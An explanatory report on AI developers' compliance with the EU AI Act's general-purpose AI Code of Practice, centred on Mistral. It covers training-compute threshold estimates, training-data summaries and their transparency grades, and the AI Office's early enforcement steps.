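Among the large Western labs, only Meta refused outright. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". In the part of his post that TipRanks reproduces, Kaplan also cited the clock-stop letter, naming Bosch, Siemens and Airbus among its backers. Mistral signed the Code even though its chief executive had backed the same letter, so a company's attitude to the AI Act is a poor guide to whether it signed.

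### Why the stakes differ

Signing demands the most from a company when the Safety and Security chapter applies to its models. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in what they wrote about the Code that they expected to follow that chapter. Mistral is the only European signatory for which it is uncertain whether the chapter applies.

The usual rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter per training token. Mistral's largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token, so only those "active" parameters count. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), the model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. Each training token therefore takes about 246 billion operations, and Mistral would reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations after about 41 trillion tokens. Someone who mistakenly used the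 total parameter count would get about 2.5 trillion tokens and conclude that Mistral had almost certainly crossed the threshold.

Mistral Large 4 replaced that model in October 2026. Mistral AI's documentation page for it, *Mistral Large 4*, gives neither a parameter count nor a token count. If the model has 52 billion active parameters, it would reach the threshold after training on about 32 trillion tokens.

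It is unknown whether Mistral trained on that much data. Its summary for a much smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Training Mistral Large 3 on 10 trillion tokens would put it at about a quarter of the threshold. But "more than 10 trillion" is the highest band on the Commission's template, so even a correctly completed summary doesn't show whether a provider used 11 trillion tokens or 50 trillion.

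Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, published on its legal site, classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. This suggests that Mistral places Large 3 in the lower tier, although the label may not be meant to distinguish between the two tiers. A published safety framework written for the Code would be better evidence that Mistral thinks one of its models is above the systemic-risk threshold.

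OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. It describes a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how the company's safety and security practices align with the Code.

The Commission can also designate models based on their capabilities, so cybersecurity could become relevant. Mistral describes Large 4 as state of the art in cybersecurity among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI acknowledges that cyber capabilities create new risks of misuse and gives defenders access to some of its tools through a special programme. Mistral cannot control access in this way once people have downloaded a model. Mistral's description alone is not a reason to designate Large 4, however, because a model can lead the open-weight group without matching the most capable closed models.

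### What Mistral discloses about its training data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, grades AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, Mistral scored zero on all of the first 26 indicators, which cover the sources and size of the training data, the people who labelled it, and the computing power, hardware and energy used in training. The graders repeatedly cited Mistral's refusal to discuss its training data.

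The graded model, Mistral Medium 3, came out before the AI Act's duties began in August 2025, so the zeros are not evidence of a breach. The index is also stricter than the law. To earn the point for data size, a developer must give a figure to one significant digit, but the Commission's template accepts a very broad band, so a company could comply fully with the Act and still score zero on that indicator.

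Mistral has since become a little more open. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B, a model released on 2 December 2025, includes several kinds of information that the company had declined to give for Medium 3. Mistral writes that it used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, between one million and one billion images, and data from users of its other products who had not opted out. It also trained the model on text generated by two of its earlier models, Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3. In the same form, Mistral confirms that it has signed the Code, including its commitments on respecting rightsholders' opt-outs, but this confirmation does not cover the safety chapter.

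Mistral wrote "NA" in the template's field for the names of the crawlers that collected data from the web, although it says on the same page that it used crawlers. The omission matters because a website owner usually needs a crawler's name to block it through robots.txt. Mistral promises that its crawlers obey robots.txt and refers readers to its documentation site for more information. The Stanford graders found only one crawler described there, and Mistral says that one fetches pages for users and does not collect training data.

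This omission may matter under the Code as well as the template. According to CADE, the AI Office reminded signatories in July 2026 that one measure in the Copyright chapter requires them to let rightsholders obtain information about their training crawlers. The empty field is the most specific gap between what Mistral signed and what it has published, but it does not prove that Mistral broke the commitment, because the company may provide the information in another way, for instance on request.

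*Mistral AI Accused of Massive Copyright Infringement in Model Training* (2026), a machine-written entry in an OECD incident database, records claims that Mistral Large 3 reproduces long passages from protected books, songs and articles, and that Mistral ignored owners' opt-outs. The second claim, if true, would contradict Mistral's summaries. The entry cites no court ruling. US signatories face similar claims. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments.

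### How the published summaries compare

The best comparison across companies comes from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. It collects the training summaries that the Act requires and grades each one for transparency and for usefulness. The grades are the researchers' judgement and have no legal force. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says the summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data.

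By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, plus 46 models that appeared to need one but for which the researchers had found none. The table shows the main companies' results, with a range where a company's models received different grades.

| Company | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
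| Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ | 0 |
| Domyn | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| Black Forest Labs | B | C | 4 |
| Fastweb | C | C+ | 0 |
| Mistral AI | C | C | 2 |
| Almawave | – | – | 3 |
| Amazon | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Google | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Microsoft | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| IBM | – | – | 4 |
| Meta (did not sign) | C | D+ | 0 |

Small European developers got the best grades in the table. Pleias uses open training data, so it has little reason to be vague about its sources. Aleph Alpha's summary for Kolibri-1 ranks among the best for transparency, but the researchers found it less useful. Mistral's grades are much closer to those of the US labs, slightly worse than OpenAI's on transparency and slightly better on usefulness. Size and business model seem to explain the grades better than nationality does. Any company that competes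 at the frontier and trains on data from across the web has reason to protect trade secrets and worry about lawsuits.

An AI Office official had noticed the same pattern in March 2026, before the grades reached this point. The official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones were hesitant to share information, including through the training summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

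Signing the Code does not seem to produce better summaries. Neither Meta nor the Swiss project Apertus is on the Commission's list of signatories, yet Meta's grades are almost the same as Anthropic's, and Apertus earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. All 46 models listed as missing a summary come from companies that signed, partly because of which companies the researchers checked. The list includes no Chinese models, although the researchers noted in August that several Chinese developers had published nothing. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the digital-rights group Open Future, criticizes three large signatories for releasing models without adequate summaries. It treats such gaps as worse for signatories because they had explicitly committed themselves to the duty.

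A missing summary is not always a breach, because one document can cover several versions of a model and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The researchers call their list preliminary. Still, they found no summary for any of four versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, the release that may have prompted the company to sign. They did find one for the later FLUX.3 and gave it a B for transparency. Mistral Large 4 is on none of their lists, perhaps because it came out only in October.

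AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) makes similar criticisms of the US labs and Mistral. It complains that no provider named the specific websites it crawled, and that the summaries were very hard to find. The researchers came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation, and had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers credited Anthropic and Mistral with publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, whereas Google used one document for models that differed significantly.

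In its own account of its compliance, published a week earlier, OpenAI describes safety testing, governance, watermarks and cybersecurity in detail but doesn't mention copyright or the training summary. The account is strongest on the safety chapter, which hardly affects Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha has done better on the training summary, which both companies must publish.

### The taskforce and the first enforcement steps

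The Signatory Taskforce, which includes European and US companies, first met on 30 January 2026. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) names OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, and the AI Office publishes a list of participants. The rules require only one meeting a year, but the group had held four by 17 July.

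At the July meeting, the AI Office also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which companies can write into their safety frameworks to let themselves proceed when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. The office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The issue matters most to competing frontier labs, and to Mistral if it has a model above the threshold. In November 2026, Mistral also joined US labs in signing the Paris Call, which is separate from the Code.

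No enforcement step against a named European signatory has become public in connection with the first information requests of August 2026. The Commission asked selected developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none had replied by publication. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, so a request may indicate a lack of earlier contact more than a suspected breach.

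The AI Office is also investigating whether companies have published proper training summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab, which cites Euractiv. The investigation could cover European signatories that are far too small for the safety rules to apply to them. On the lab's preliminary count, Black Forest Labs and Almawave have more missing summaries than Meta, which refused to sign.
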